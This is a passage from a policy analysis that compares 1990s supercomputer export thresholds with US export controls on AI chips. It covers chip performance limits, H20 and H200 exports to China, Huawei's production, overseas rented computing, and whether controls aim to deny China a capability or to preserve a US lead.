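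An equally explicit argument that MTOPS is a poor guide to AI chips is hard to find. Other critics reach conclusions close to Lewis's. ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) calls the Biden administration's chip policy largely a failure from the start, though it supports keeping advanced AI technology from the Chinese military. In *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence*, Triolo wants to keep export controls but with thresholds that adapt to the industry, similar to the yearly review the Stanford team recommended in 1995.

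Lewis's account of the 1990s is partly right. He attributes the constant revisions of the performance limit to foreign availability, but GAO found in 1998 that foreign competitors supplied few fast computers to Tier 3 countries. The pressure on the limit came mainly from American products. It is also uncertain how far American refusals prompted China's early supercomputer programme. His points about faster chips and combining machines are better supported, and both apply to AI chips.

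**Faster chips.** The B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of the H100 and about 7.2 times that of the A100, the chip that BIS's first limits matched. This growth alone does not force BIS to raise the limit, since these are the chips it wants to control. The MTOPS limit came under pressure when ordinary products approached it, and something similar has begun to happen with AI chips. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, already exceeded the 4,800 TPP limit in 2023. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre that had analysed more than 900 AI chip products, points out that a general-purpose processor would also need a licence if it crossed the limits, although BIS had not named such processors among the chips it meant to control.

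BIS can deal with this in a way that officials in the 1990s could not, by treating chips differently if they are not designed or marketed for data centres. The 2023 rule exempted such chips if their total processing performance was below 4,800, and gave faster ones an easier procedure. BIS can therefore loosen controls on gaming cards without loosening them on data-centre chips such as the H100. The distinction will be harder to maintain for general-purpose processors, because companies use the same ones in AI data centres and in ordinary servers.

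**The same result now takes less computation.** Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between sellers also lowered the price, so the amount of computation probably fell by less. A limit on TPP does not cover improvements in software, so a chip below the limit can do more useful AI work each year without any change to its design.

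**Combining weaker chips.** The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* describes pending exports of more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, to Chinese companies including ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Each H20 has less than a sixth of the TPP of an H100, but the whole order would have had as much as 194,000 H100s:

1,300,000 × 2,368 ÷ 15,832 = 194,000

A customer using H20s needs more than six times as many chips for the same peak performance, plus the extra electricity and connections those chips require. This is a serious disadvantage in training, but it matters less for running a finished model, which Nvidia optimised the H20 to do.

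Separate American rules already restrict the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size. The institute thinks that Tencent very likely broke these rules by installing H20s in a facility that trained a large model, and that DeepSeek, another Chinese AI developer, probably did too. BIS therefore has rules that cover clusters, which the CTP formula left out, but enforcing them requires finding a cluster and proving what is in it.

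**Rival suppliers.** Two of Huawei's chips exceed the TPP limit of 4,800, and the faster one has about three-quarters of the H200's TPP. Huawei surprised many people in September 2023 by releasing a phone with a 7-nanometre processor from the Chinese manufacturer SMIC. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that SMIC lacked the most advanced equipment for printing circuits, so it used older machines and split each complex pattern into several simpler exposures. CSIS sees the surprise as part of a wider pattern of underestimating China's ability to work around technical thresholds.

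Huawei's output was much less impressive than its designs. In June 2025 Kessler told Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 of its AI chips that year, though he had an interest in a low estimate because it made the controls look effective. If all 200,000 were 910Cs, their total TPP would equal that of about 152,000 H100s, less than the single order for H20s. Huawei has presumably increased production since then. But its early output may overstate what it can make with Chinese parts, because it had stockpiled foreign chip components and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, before the controls took effect.

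### Why AI chips may be easier to control

In the 1990s American officials tried to control finished computers after dealers had begun to sell them in large numbers. The supply of advanced AI chips is more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the H100, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which use extreme ultraviolet light. A government that can influence a few such companies does not have to track every dealer.

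Under the November 2026 rule, manufacturers and the companies that package chips need a licence to transfer advanced chips unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer, Holland & Knight report. TSMC and Samsung began to pause some shipments to Chinese designers after the rule appeared, according to the Financial Times, cited in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. Controls on workstations in the 1990s could not have stopped production at the factory in this way, because the same processors went into millions of harmless computers.

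Scarcity also makes each exported chip more valuable. The Institute for Progress calculates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, because both need the same type of memory. Since a B200 has 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, the United States would lose 1.7 units of computing for every unit that China gained. This assumes that memory makers cannot expand production, which is reasonable for a few months but too pessimistic over several years.

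Concentrated production does not prevent diversion after the chips leave the factory. Megaspeed, the South-East Asian company under investigation, reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. SMIC's success shows that a manufacturer can get further with older equipment than regulators expect. The evidence suggests that Chinese companies can obtain and produce advanced chips, but so far not as many as they want, which is a weaker claim than advocates of controls might like to make.

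**The size of leading systems.** Developers train the most advanced models on large clusters, which are harder to hide than a 1990s server. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated in November 2026 that Chinese companies rented about a fifth of their AI computing abroad, and about a third of the computing suitable for training leading models. That third was equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s. ChinaTalk calls these figures illustrative, and in April it had estimated the rented share of all Chinese AI computing at more than a third.

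The physical locations are better known. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas computing that the research organisation Epoch AI tracks at centres linked to Chinese tenants. Inspectors could visit three sites much more easily than they could have traced thousands of servers sold through dealers. But the argument from size applies mainly to training. Once a model is finished, a company can run copies on many small clusters, and anyone who steals it does not need the cluster that trained it.

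The same *AI Index* found that the computation used to train notable models doubled about every five months, which would be about a 28-fold increase in two years. If chips become 2.3 times as fast over the same period, a developer will need about twelve times as many chips or will have to use them for longer. Someone who wants to train a leading model therefore cannot wait for one chip to become fast enough.

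The minimum performance needed for many weapons calculations was more stable. In 1995 the Stanford team estimated that a country with test data needed about 10,000 MTOPS to simulate nuclear explosions. A single H100 has a peak speed about 6,700 times that level for 64-bit numbers. No realistic limit could have kept 10,000 MTOPS out of reach for thirty years.

The contrast is only partial, because engineers on military projects also kept wanting faster computers, and many uses of AI need a roughly fixed level of performance. A military that wants to translate intercepted messages or identify vehicles in photographs may be satisfied with a model several years behind the best. For such a military, the fall in prices that the *AI Index* reports matters more than the growth in training.

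### Denying a capability or preserving a lead

A government may set a threshold to stop another country from doing something at all, or to keep that country behind. BIS's 2023 rule cited both aims. It called the controls critical for preventing or limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and surveillance systems, and warned that China wanted to use AI to surpass the United States militarily. The January 2026 rule put more weight on the second aim. Its conditions are supposed to ensure that China's advanced computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States".

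An example with invented numbers shows why technical progress defeats the first aim sooner. Suppose a particular AI capability needs 100,000 chips today, and a rival country has 10,000. Better software cuts the number needed to a third each year, while the rival doubles its stock. The time until the rival has enough is:

log(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log(3 × 2) = 1.3 years

Even if export controls stopped the rival from getting any more chips, better software alone would let it reach the capability in 2.1 years. A limit can delay a rival from reaching a fixed capability but is unlikely to prevent it permanently.

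Now suppose that the leading country has 100,000 chips and triples its stock each year. After two years it has 900,000, against the rival's 40,000. Its lead has grown from 10 to 1 to more than 22 to 1, even though the rival acquired the original capability months earlier. Better software has not closed this gap, because the leader can use it too. At its present rate, the rival would take 3.3 years from the start to reach the leader's initial 100,000 chips.

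ChinaTalk expects the gap between Chinese and American AI models to be narrower than the gap in computing power, since a follower can learn from the leader's published work, train a model on the answers of a better one, or steal the model itself. These shortcuts are a stronger objection to the second aim than faster chips are. But ChinaTalk adds that a company needs computing power to offer even a copied model to many customers.

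ChinaTalk estimates that the November 2026 rule will delay China's computing for leading models by about six months. Months of delay are a suitable measure for a policy meant to preserve a lead. Each additional tenth of China's rented computing that the rule stops adds a little more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The largest uncertainty is how much of that rented computing the rule will reach, given possible licences, exemptions and diversion.

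The two aims also lead to different judgements about raising a limit. If BIS wants to deny China a capability, allowing H200s into the country defeats that aim for anything an H200 makes possible. If it wants to preserve a lead, it can let the limit rise as long as American companies have better chips and more of them. A rising limit may then be working as intended, while a fixed one would eventually restrict ordinary products without adding much protection.

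But a limit on the speed of each chip cannot preserve a lead unless officials also control the number of chips. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, according to a House of Representatives disclosure cited by ChinaTalk. BIS returned the applications without action. Approving them would have added about as much computing as China's entire rented supply, even though no chip exceeded 21,000 TPP. Direct exports to China are capped at half the quantity shipped to American customers, but that cap rises with American purchases. If American customers receive two million H200s, Chinese buyers may receive one million.

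The value of a six-month delay depends on how fast AI develops. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argues that critics of looser controls mainly worry that AI far more capable than people is close. If it is not, Brookings argues, strict controls may shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market and achieve little. In February 2026 it supported this argument by claiming that progress had levelled off, which the models released later that year contradicted. The conditional argument still makes sense. Six months could matter a great deal if AI systems soon take over much of the work of improving AI, and much less if they improve slowly enough for a rival to catch up before the difference has military consequences.
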